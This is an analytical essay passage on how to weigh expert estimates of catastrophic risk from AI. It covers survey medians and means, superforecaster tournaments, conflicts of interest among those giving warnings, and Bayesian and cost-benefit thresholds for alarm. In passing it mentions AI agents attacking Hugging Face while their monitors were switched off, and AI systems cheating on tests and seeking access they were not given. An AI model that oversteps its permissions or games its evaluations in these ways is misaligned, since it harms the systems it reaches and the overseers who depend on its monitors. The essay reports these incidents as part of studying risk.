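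Guesses can still be worth collecting. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, argues in its *FAQ* that any policy on AI is already a bet on somebody's guess about the future. She prefers the open guesses of many informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also warns that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable".

### How one survey produces both "5 per cent" and "one in six"

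Grace's survey is the source of the most quoted numbers in this debate. In autumn 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about the end of human control, chosen at random. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these answers:

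| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first question, limited to the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is the average. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16.3 per cent, which almost exactly matches the first row. About half of the mean comes from the person who said 80. Without that person, the median would still be 5 per cent, but the mean would fall to 9.2 per cent.

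From the same set of answers, journalists can report that AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent, which is the median, or at one in six, which is the mean. They could also report that between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. Using the mean amounts to picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's view, which is reasonable only if the people who answered 80 per cent are as likely to be right as everyone else.

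All three journalists would mislead their readers if they wrote only "extinction", because the question also covered permanent disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes this mistake when it describes the 14.4 per cent as an extinction risk. Grace thinks many respondents may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction, since some mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

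The answers in the table are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so respondents should have given lower answers to the second question than to the first. They gave higher ones, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit to the first question did not change the median. The survey's forecasts of when AI would outperform people at every task were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. When the researchers fixed the probability and asked for a date, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away, but when they fixed the dates and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away.

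The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, found the largest wording effect in a survey of the public. It gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace doubts that this explains her results, because a researcher who meant one in a million would probably enter 0 or 1 per cent rather than 5. Her reasoning seems right, but nobody seems to have run the same test on AI experts.

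### Who answers, and what they know

Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, so critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. The team had tried to prevent this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. The best check is the group who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 per cent.

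This is good evidence against the critics, but if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5 per cent can't owe much to expertise. It may be closer to what a technically educated person says about a risk that sounds possible but unlikely. The figure has also barely changed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a median of 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome in a 2016 survey of researchers, years before ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by June 2026.

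About 68 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

Self-selected groups can give far higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a version of Grace's first question before a talk on AI and extinction. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' 16.2. People who go to such a talk are presumably more worried than most, and two more years of AI progress may also have raised the number.

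Researchers seem less worried about catastrophe when a survey asks an open question. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) cites a University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns. The article is anonymous and not a strong source, but the contrast is plausible and doesn't mean that either survey is wrong. A researcher can believe there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster and still mention disinformation when asked what worries her, because she sees it every day.

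Expertise in AI also doesn't cover everything needed to judge the risk of a catastrophe. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how a pandemic spreads or how a power grid fails. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that hardly anyone has expertise in both AI development and the areas where the harm would occur.

### Superforecasters against domain experts

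One alternative is to ask superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions settled within a couple of years. From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants worked in teams, had to write down their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and persuasion.

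Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

| What AI causes by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 0.38% | 3% |

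The estimates behind the medians varied enormously. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculates that the middle 90 per cent of the tournament's extinction estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions in the table, and they were an unusual group. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 per cent of all the experts, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as a leading danger to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out before the end of the tournament.

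Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This may reflect familiarity rather than better judgment. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did well mainly at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared short-range predictions with outcomes for the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by September 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this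 a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', though still not very accurate. Across all the subjects, the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. The institute also found no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run danger. Someone who underestimated AI's progress on a mathematics benchmark was probably wrong about how fast AI improves, which is the first premise of the argument for catastrophe, but could still be right that such systems will be controllable. Beliefs about timing do affect estimates of the danger, however. When the institute later asked participants to assume that human-level AI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts'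 rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports a survey held in April and May. It sets a demanding standard for artificial general intelligence. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey also repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040. Both groups had raised their expectations, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

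Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of seeing it by 2050 falls to roughly 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions. One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already looked cautious. Experts and superforecasters expected the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

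### What counts as a catastrophe

The estimates depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. In the panel's next survey, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent, and the public put it at 35 per cent.

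The experts think a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is more likely if AI improves quickly. They put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Even with such rapid progress, they give only a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2030, so most of the risk comes later. The survey therefore gives little support to Coxon's deadline of the end of the decade. But it closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some participants might answer differently now.

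*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in three anonymous rounds that let them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent. This seems to contradict a 1 per cent chance by 2030, but "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone. Axios printed the figure in an article headlined "Here's how AI could kill us all", where few readers would guess that financial losses alone could count as catastrophic.

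### Why the experts disagree

In one study, discussion between the two sides narrowed this split only slightly. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours each and the worried group 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

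Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. Both also gave powerful AI about a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The institute attributes much of this disagreement to outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. The July attack on Hugging Face is at least partly the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for, though it fell far short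 of showing that an AI could copy itself and escape shutdown.

The two groups' estimates were surprisingly close over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of a disaster in the next thousand years at 30 per cent and the worried group put it at 40 per cent, counting a collapse in human well-being as a disaster. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in podcast interviews and measured it. Of the root disagreements about existential risk, about 40 per cent were over what causes what, 26 per cent over forecasts, 19 per cent over current facts and 11 per cent over values. The pessimists tended to see AI as something that emerges from training with abilities nobody planned, and the optimists as something people design. Language models classified the disagreements, so the percentages are rough, but the months of human discussion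 showed a similar pattern. More facts about today's models will help resolve the disagreement only if they also show which of these two pictures is better.

Another explanation is that sceptics haven't studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any aim gives a system a reason to seek power.

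Field reports in his abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but one of his tables implies that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Either way, most knew very little. Reading about it would not necessarily convert them, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. Still, this unfamiliarity weakens appeals to the authority of sceptics in general, because people can't have rejected an argument they have never encountered. Even in this divided group, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

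### Is the talk of doom a sales pitch?

Many of the people giving the warnings make money from AI, which is another reason for doubt. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story of doom on everyone else. He thinks the story flatters a class of supposedly brilliant men by suggesting that their creation must be dangerous because only geniuses could have made it. He complains that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger hardly asked where their claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

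Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, thinks that describing AI as an unstoppable force shifts blame, because it leaves nobody responsible for what he considers badly programmed software on the computers of some very large companies. He notes that Coxon never mentioned people whom chatbots had allegedly encouraged to kill themselves, and he quotes a Fortune journalist who asked why Coxon produced no emails, screenshots or dangerous projects to shut down. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the panic a misdirection from the failure of American regulators. He points out that Altman and Musk quickly used the fear in their own call for a slowdown. A slowdown could suit the leaders if it happened on their terms, as Palihapitiya also suspected.

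Parts of this are persuasive. Building a model doesn't make someone an authority on the future of civilisation, especially when the builders can't explain how the model works. Coxon's posts were short of specifics. But METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provided many, and it made OpenAI look careless and its agents look dangerous. OpenAI chose to run them with the monitors off, and saying that a system is hard to control hardly excuses that.

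Part of Bode's criticism misses the argument for loss of control. He objects that there is no evidence that software is about to gain human-level awareness, but the argument requires only a system that steers towards an outcome, whether or not it is aware. He also accepts that criminals or terrorists could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or take down a power grid, which is much of what the worried experts fear.

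The dates don't fit the claim that companies invented the fear to sell AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and researchers surveyed in 2016 already gave the familiar 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Ball knows this history and takes it as a sign that the public has been "groomed for years". Companies can exploit a fear they didn't invent, so the dates don't show whether they are doing so now.

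Not all the warnings come from people who are selling something. In 2023, Dorsey's *Are AI Experts Worried About Its Threat to Humanity?* listed among the worried experts Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. These people may enjoy attention or influence, but they would probably have earned more by keeping quiet. People who play down the danger can also profit from doing so. LeCun has founded an AI company, and Zitron sells a newsletter about the AI bubble. Lanier, whom Dorsey quotes comparing the fear to an end-of-days religion, works for Microsoft.

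Lawyers give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, and some of the companies' statements qualify. Good examples are "our monitors were switched off" and "we don't have a plan for aligning superintelligence". "Our product may be powerful enough to end the world" is a poor example, because a company that says this is also telling investors that its product is powerful. Warnings can also bring regulation that the company doesn't want. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, which doesn't fit the claim that the company was using fear to get favourable rules.

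### How far a warning should move a listener

Self-interest is a reason to discount a warning, but it doesn't say by how much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, does:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI is on course to cause a catastrophe. For a warning to raise her estimate to 5 per cent, her odds must go from 1:99 to 1:19, which means multiplying them by 99 ÷ 19, or about 5.2. The warning must therefore be about five times as likely if AI is on course to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. How sincere or frightening the warning is matters only if it affects this ratio.

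The numbers below are purely illustrative. Each is the chance that one person, picked in advance, gives a public warning in a given year.

| Who gives the warning | If the danger is real | If it isn't | Ratio | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of an AI company | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Employee who resigns in protest | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5 | 4.8% |
| Outside academic | 30% | 10% | 3 | 2.9% |

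The chief executive's warning is weak evidence because he has other reasons to give it, such as attracting idealistic staff or influencing legislation. A statement that cost him money would be stronger evidence. The academic has fewer such motives, but she sees less of what happens inside the companies.

The resignation is weaker evidence than it looks, since the listener didn't pick the employee in advance but heard about him because he resigned. If the companies have 5,000 employees who might do this, the chance that at least one of them does is 99 per cent when the danger is real and 63 per cent when it isn't. The ratio is only about 1.6, hardly better than the chief executive's. The number of resignations is more informative. On these numbers, a real danger would produce about five a year and a false alarm about one, so exactly one would be reassuring. Several in a year, as there were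 in 2026, would be more worrying, provided that the first didn't simply prompt the others.

An insider's warning is also limited as evidence, because it can be more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one only if the insider has noticed something about that world. Employees can see unreleased models and how managers respond to bad safety results, but no internal document shows whether people will be able to control superintelligence. An insider who describes what he saw therefore deserves more attention than one who gives a percentage chance of catastrophe.

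### Warnings from one circle

If five academics reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement would be powerful evidence. With a ratio of 3 each, they would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the listener's estimate from 1 per cent to 71 per cent. If one of them had merely convinced the other four, the combined ratio would stay close to 3, and her estimate should rise only to about 3 per cent. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the other four had at least checked the argument before accepting it, and each contributed a ratio of 1.2, her estimate would rise to 6 per cent.

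Many of the people who warn about AI belong to one circle. They read the same books, move between the same companies, and often know each other through effective altruism. The institute recruited the worried participants for its 2023 discussions through that movement and through Open Philanthropy, a closely linked foundation that also funded the project. In both groups in those discussions, learning that their own peers had changed their minds was one of the things most likely to change participants' views. That is sensible for an individual, but it means that 50 signatures may represent only a few separate judgements. Superforecasters form an even smaller circle, so their agreement should be discounted for the same reason.

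A listener also has to count the academics who don't warn her. If 30 per cent of academics would warn her in a dangerous world and 10 per cent in a safe one, each warning multiplies the odds of danger by 30 ÷ 10, or 3, and each academic who stays calm multiplies them by 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78. Four calm academics therefore almost cancel one alarmed one. Newspapers rarely interview the calm ones, which is a good reason to prefer surveys to headlines, despite the surveys' faults.

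### Choosing between divided experts

Averaging the two camps' estimates doesn't produce an obvious single figure, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of the worried group's 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, a multiplicative average that some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, gives 1.7 per cent.

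It is more useful to ask how sure one would have to be that the sceptics are right. A person who is 90 per cent confident in them, and gives the worried group the other 10, ends up at

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

She would need to be more than 95 per cent confident in the sceptics to put the risk below 1 per cent. That is a lot of confidence to place in either side when neither has a record on the question and superforecasters have already had to raise their expectations of AI.

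This calculation can be abused, because anyone certain enough of doom will raise the total even if given little weight. Somebody who gave Yampolskiy a tenth of the weight would never get below 10 per cent, whatever everyone else believed. Experts therefore have to earn their weight, through predictions that came true or arguments that survived criticism from people who wanted them to fail. The worried experts have earned some. They and their colleagues expected AI systems to cheat on tests and seek access they were not given, well before any had done so outside a laboratory, and the tournament's experts were less surprised by AI's progress than the superforecasters were. This record makes 0.12 per cent look overconfident, though it doesn't show that 20 per cent is right.

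## How likely a catastrophe must be to justify alarm

Suppose someone weighs up the experts' estimates and settles on a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whether that is a lot depends on what she could do about it and what she would have to give up to do so. Most people would go ahead with a picnic despite a 2 per cent chance of rain, but would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2 per cent chance of crashing.

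### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and e the share of the risk that some precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to p(1 − e)L, but someone has to pay the precaution's cost, C. The precaution is therefore worth having when

p × e × L > C.

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, a 5 per cent risk amounts to 410 million expected deaths, and a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would prevent 41 million of them. At the 0.12 per cent that the sceptics gave in the 2023 discussions, the same precaution would prevent 984,000 expected deaths, a little less than the yearly death toll on the world's roads. Both results are somewhat too high, because the experts' figures include outcomes in which people lose control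 of the future but survive.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. In Jones's main case, the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of its GDP every year for a decade on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent and the country gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP.

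The 15.8 per cent figure depends heavily on guesses about how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend would be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. When he ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

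In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States spend $400 billion over ten years to guard against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect this to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Counting only American lives, at a cautious $7 million each, and discounting future benefits steeply, they value that reduction at $646 billion.

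They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85 per cent, so the package would remove roughly 5 per cent of it. In Jones's main case, the same money would remove about 0.5 per cent of the risk from AI. The two calculations cover different dangers and neither figure comes from a measurement, but a tenfold gap in e matters as much as a tenfold gap in p. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about p but hardly anyone about e. A precaution can also increase the risk, which would make e negative.

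### Counting the people who die while the world waits

Slowing AI down could lead to deaths that research spending wouldn't. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to cure many of the diseases that kill them. If it would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay that cut a 5 per cent risk by a tenth would save 41 million expected lives and lose 62 million. A delay that reduced the risk by the same amount would save more lives than it lost only if it lasted less than about eight months.

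The table gives the longest delay that would save more lives than it cost.

| Risk | Share the delay removes | Expected lives saved | Longest delay if AI would prevent all deaths | If it would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 164 million | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 5% | 10% | 41 million | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| 5% | 2% | 8.2 million | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| 0.12% | 10% | 984,000 | 6 days | 8 weeks |

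The choice of expert makes the biggest difference, because the worried group's estimate of 20 per cent is 167 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. But people who agree on a 5 per cent risk can still disagree about a pause if they differ on what a year of safety work would achieve or how quickly AI would cure diseases.

The fullest case for counting these deaths comes from Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with a fatal heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. When the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never having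 it, launching with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Other researchers have set far lower limits on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, would accept developing such AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28 per cent, even if the AI made the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, want the risk to be negligible, for example under 0.001 per cent a century, because extinction is permanent.

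Much of the gap between 0.28 and 97 per cent comes from whether the benefit is extra money or extra years of life. Extra money matters less and less to people who are already rich, so hardly any amount of it is worth a serious risk of death. Extra years of life are much easier to weigh against the years people might lose. Jones reports a similar result in his earlier work, where fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates.

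Few people face a choice between now and never, however. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended that earlier model to allow a pause for safety work and economic growth without AI, and found that both weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Bostrom has a model of timing as well. If m₀ is today's yearly death rate, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, then waiting is better than launching at once when

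p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

He treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only when p is above about 19 per cent. If it removes half, the threshold falls to 3.4 per cent.

But 2.5 per cent is too high for a short delay. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that about 0.76 per cent of people die each year. The rate is lower because most deaths come late in life. With that rate and the slower safety progress, waiting becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 6 per cent, instead of 19. Many of the worried experts are above 6 per cent and most superforecasters are far below it, so this correction moves the threshold into the range where people disagree.

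In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He doesn't recommend a policy, but he does suggest moving quickly towards very capable AI and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully, when researchers could study the real system. In an introduction to the online version, he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. Even so, Haggstrom calls the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

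Even someone who accepts the 97 per cent has reason to be alarmed. A patient who is right to have the operation still wants the best surgeon, the most careful preparation and, if there is time, a few more tests. The deaths that a delay would cause are an argument against some responses to the danger, but they don't reduce the danger itself.

### How much evidence an alarm needs

Anyone deciding whether to raise an alarm can make two mistakes. A false alarm has a cost F. A miss, which means staying quiet when the danger is real, has a cost M, the loss that the alarm would have prevented. On the evidence available, raising the alarm is better if

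(probability of danger) × M > (probability of no danger) × F.

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio, the same ratio that measured the strength of each warning in the previous section. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × F/M.

If the starting probability is 1 per cent and a false alarm does a thousandth as much harm as a miss, the right-hand side is 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1. Raising the alarm is then still the better choice even if the evidence is nearly ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Evidence that reassuring would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm a thousand times as large as that of a false alarm is just enough to justify responding.

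How strong the evidence must be depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss. If it does a tenth as much, the evidence has to be about ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. None of the single warnings in the earlier illustration, with likelihood ratios of 1.5 to 5, would be enough. For an alarm that leads to more monitoring and research, a harm ratio of 1 to 1,000 or lower might be about right. For a one-year worldwide delay that removed a tenth of the risk but held back cures that would have prevented up to 62 million deaths, the harm ratio would be nearer 1 to 13, and the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 8. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to be alarmed because they have different responses in mind.

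The same logic applies to smoke detectors. They go off when someone burns toast because a few seconds of noise is trivial compared with a fire that nobody notices. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this comparison to explain why evolution left people so prone to anxiety. If running from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. He concludes that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms and still perfectly normal. That figure strictly applies only to noises right at the threshold, since some noises make a lion much more likely, but most flights could well be needless.

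This works because running away takes little effort and, in his example, protects the runner completely. It also works because the legs keep responding after false alarms, which people may not do. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a paper on weather warnings, Roulston and Smith (2004) defend Aesop's shepherd boy by estimating what false alarms and wolf attacks cost. Six villagers who run up a hill for an hour lose $60 of work, and a wolf might kill three sheep worth $600. By this estimate, the boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10 per cent, and the villagers should tolerate as many as nine false alarms in ten, but in the fable they give up after two or three.

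The best threshold for issuing a warning rises when false alarms make people stop listening. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, every probability is equally common in the forecasts, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold t at which forecasters issue it. With a lower threshold, forecasters warn of more storms but fewer people obey. If protection costs almost nothing, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to t(1 − t²), which is greatest when 3t² = 1, at a threshold of about 58 per cent. In another version, with a more tolerant public and protection that costs 1 per cent of the possible loss, the best threshold is about 30 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if false alarms didn't reduce trust.

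Warnings about AI need not wait until the risk reaches 30 per cent. Raising the threshold for warnings helps most when forecasters often become very confident before a storm. It helps much less with rare events, because there are so few confident forecasts to wait for, and with AI there may be none. Forecasters can also learn how the public reacts to warnings over hundreds of storms, but after an extinction there would be no public left to observe.

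A better solution is to separate the forecast from the decision by giving people the probability. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people made better decisions when given probabilities than when given only a best guess, though still not the best possible ones. But people can still misjudge a forecaster who gives a probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers see no wolf and decide that the boy is an alarmist, although his forecast was compatible with no wolf appearing. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent will probably be told in 2035 that he was wrong, because by his own estimate the catastrophe probably won't have happened.

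### Pascal's mugging and other objections

This kind of multiplication can be exploited. Suppose a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives in return. The victim thinks this is almost certainly false, but however small a probability she gives it, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. If the case for alarm about AI had the same structure, that would be a reason to distrust the multiplication.

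Bengio replies that 5 per cent is far larger than the tiny probabilities in the wager, and that the losses need not be infinite. He seems clearly right. Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 1 in 830, and insurers deal with risks of that size every day. The calculations above also use a finite loss, the lives of 8.2 billion people who already exist.

The objection is much stronger against arguments that rely on enormous numbers of future people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on physics experiments, considers requiring that the risk be far below one in a million billion per year. With today's population, that risk means less than one expected death in 100,000 years, so only the loss of a vast future could justify the requirement. Shulman and Thornley complain that this sort of reasoning "overshoots", because governments that followed it would impose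 extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. They avoid the problem by showing that benefits to the present generation alone justify spending far more.

The probabilities are made up, as critics complain, but a decision requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Shulman and Thornley suggest that AI safety and governance might need up to $10 billion over a decade. With their lowest value for American lives and a 5 per cent risk of everyone dying, this spending pays for itself if it removes one part in 11,500 of the risk. If the risk is 0.12 per cent, it has to remove about one part in 280. It is hard to doubt that the spending could achieve the first reduction, and the second seems achievable, so it hardly matters which expert's estimate is used. A made-up number could easily lead to the wrong decision about a year's delay, because the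 break-even probability is about 8 per cent if AI would abolish death and below 1 per cent if it would prevent only a tenth of deaths. Bengio himself says the surveys are an important signal but not enough to drive policy alone.

Some critics would rather drop probabilities and follow the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. But this principle can support both sides. If AI might kill everyone, the principle favours stopping it. But stopping it could also cause serious harm, because AI might cure cancer or prevent a pandemic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain, while there is no consensus that the danger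 exists.

McGinnis's comparison is uneven because the certain benefits come mostly from today's AI, while a limit on superintelligence would delay benefits that are about as speculative as the danger. The one real difference between the two sides is that people can end a delay but can't reverse an extinction. That favours caution, though less than it might seem, because deaths during the delay are also irreversible and Bostrom worries that a pause could become a permanent ban.

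The most sensible use of the precautionary principle is to look for the cheapest precautions. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks regulators facing a risk of catastrophe only to choose the least costly means of achieving their ends, not to balance costs and benefits. Working monitors in a hacking test are cheap and don't delay anyone's cancer treatment, so the principle favours them whichever danger one fears more.

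### Fear that fits and fear that helps

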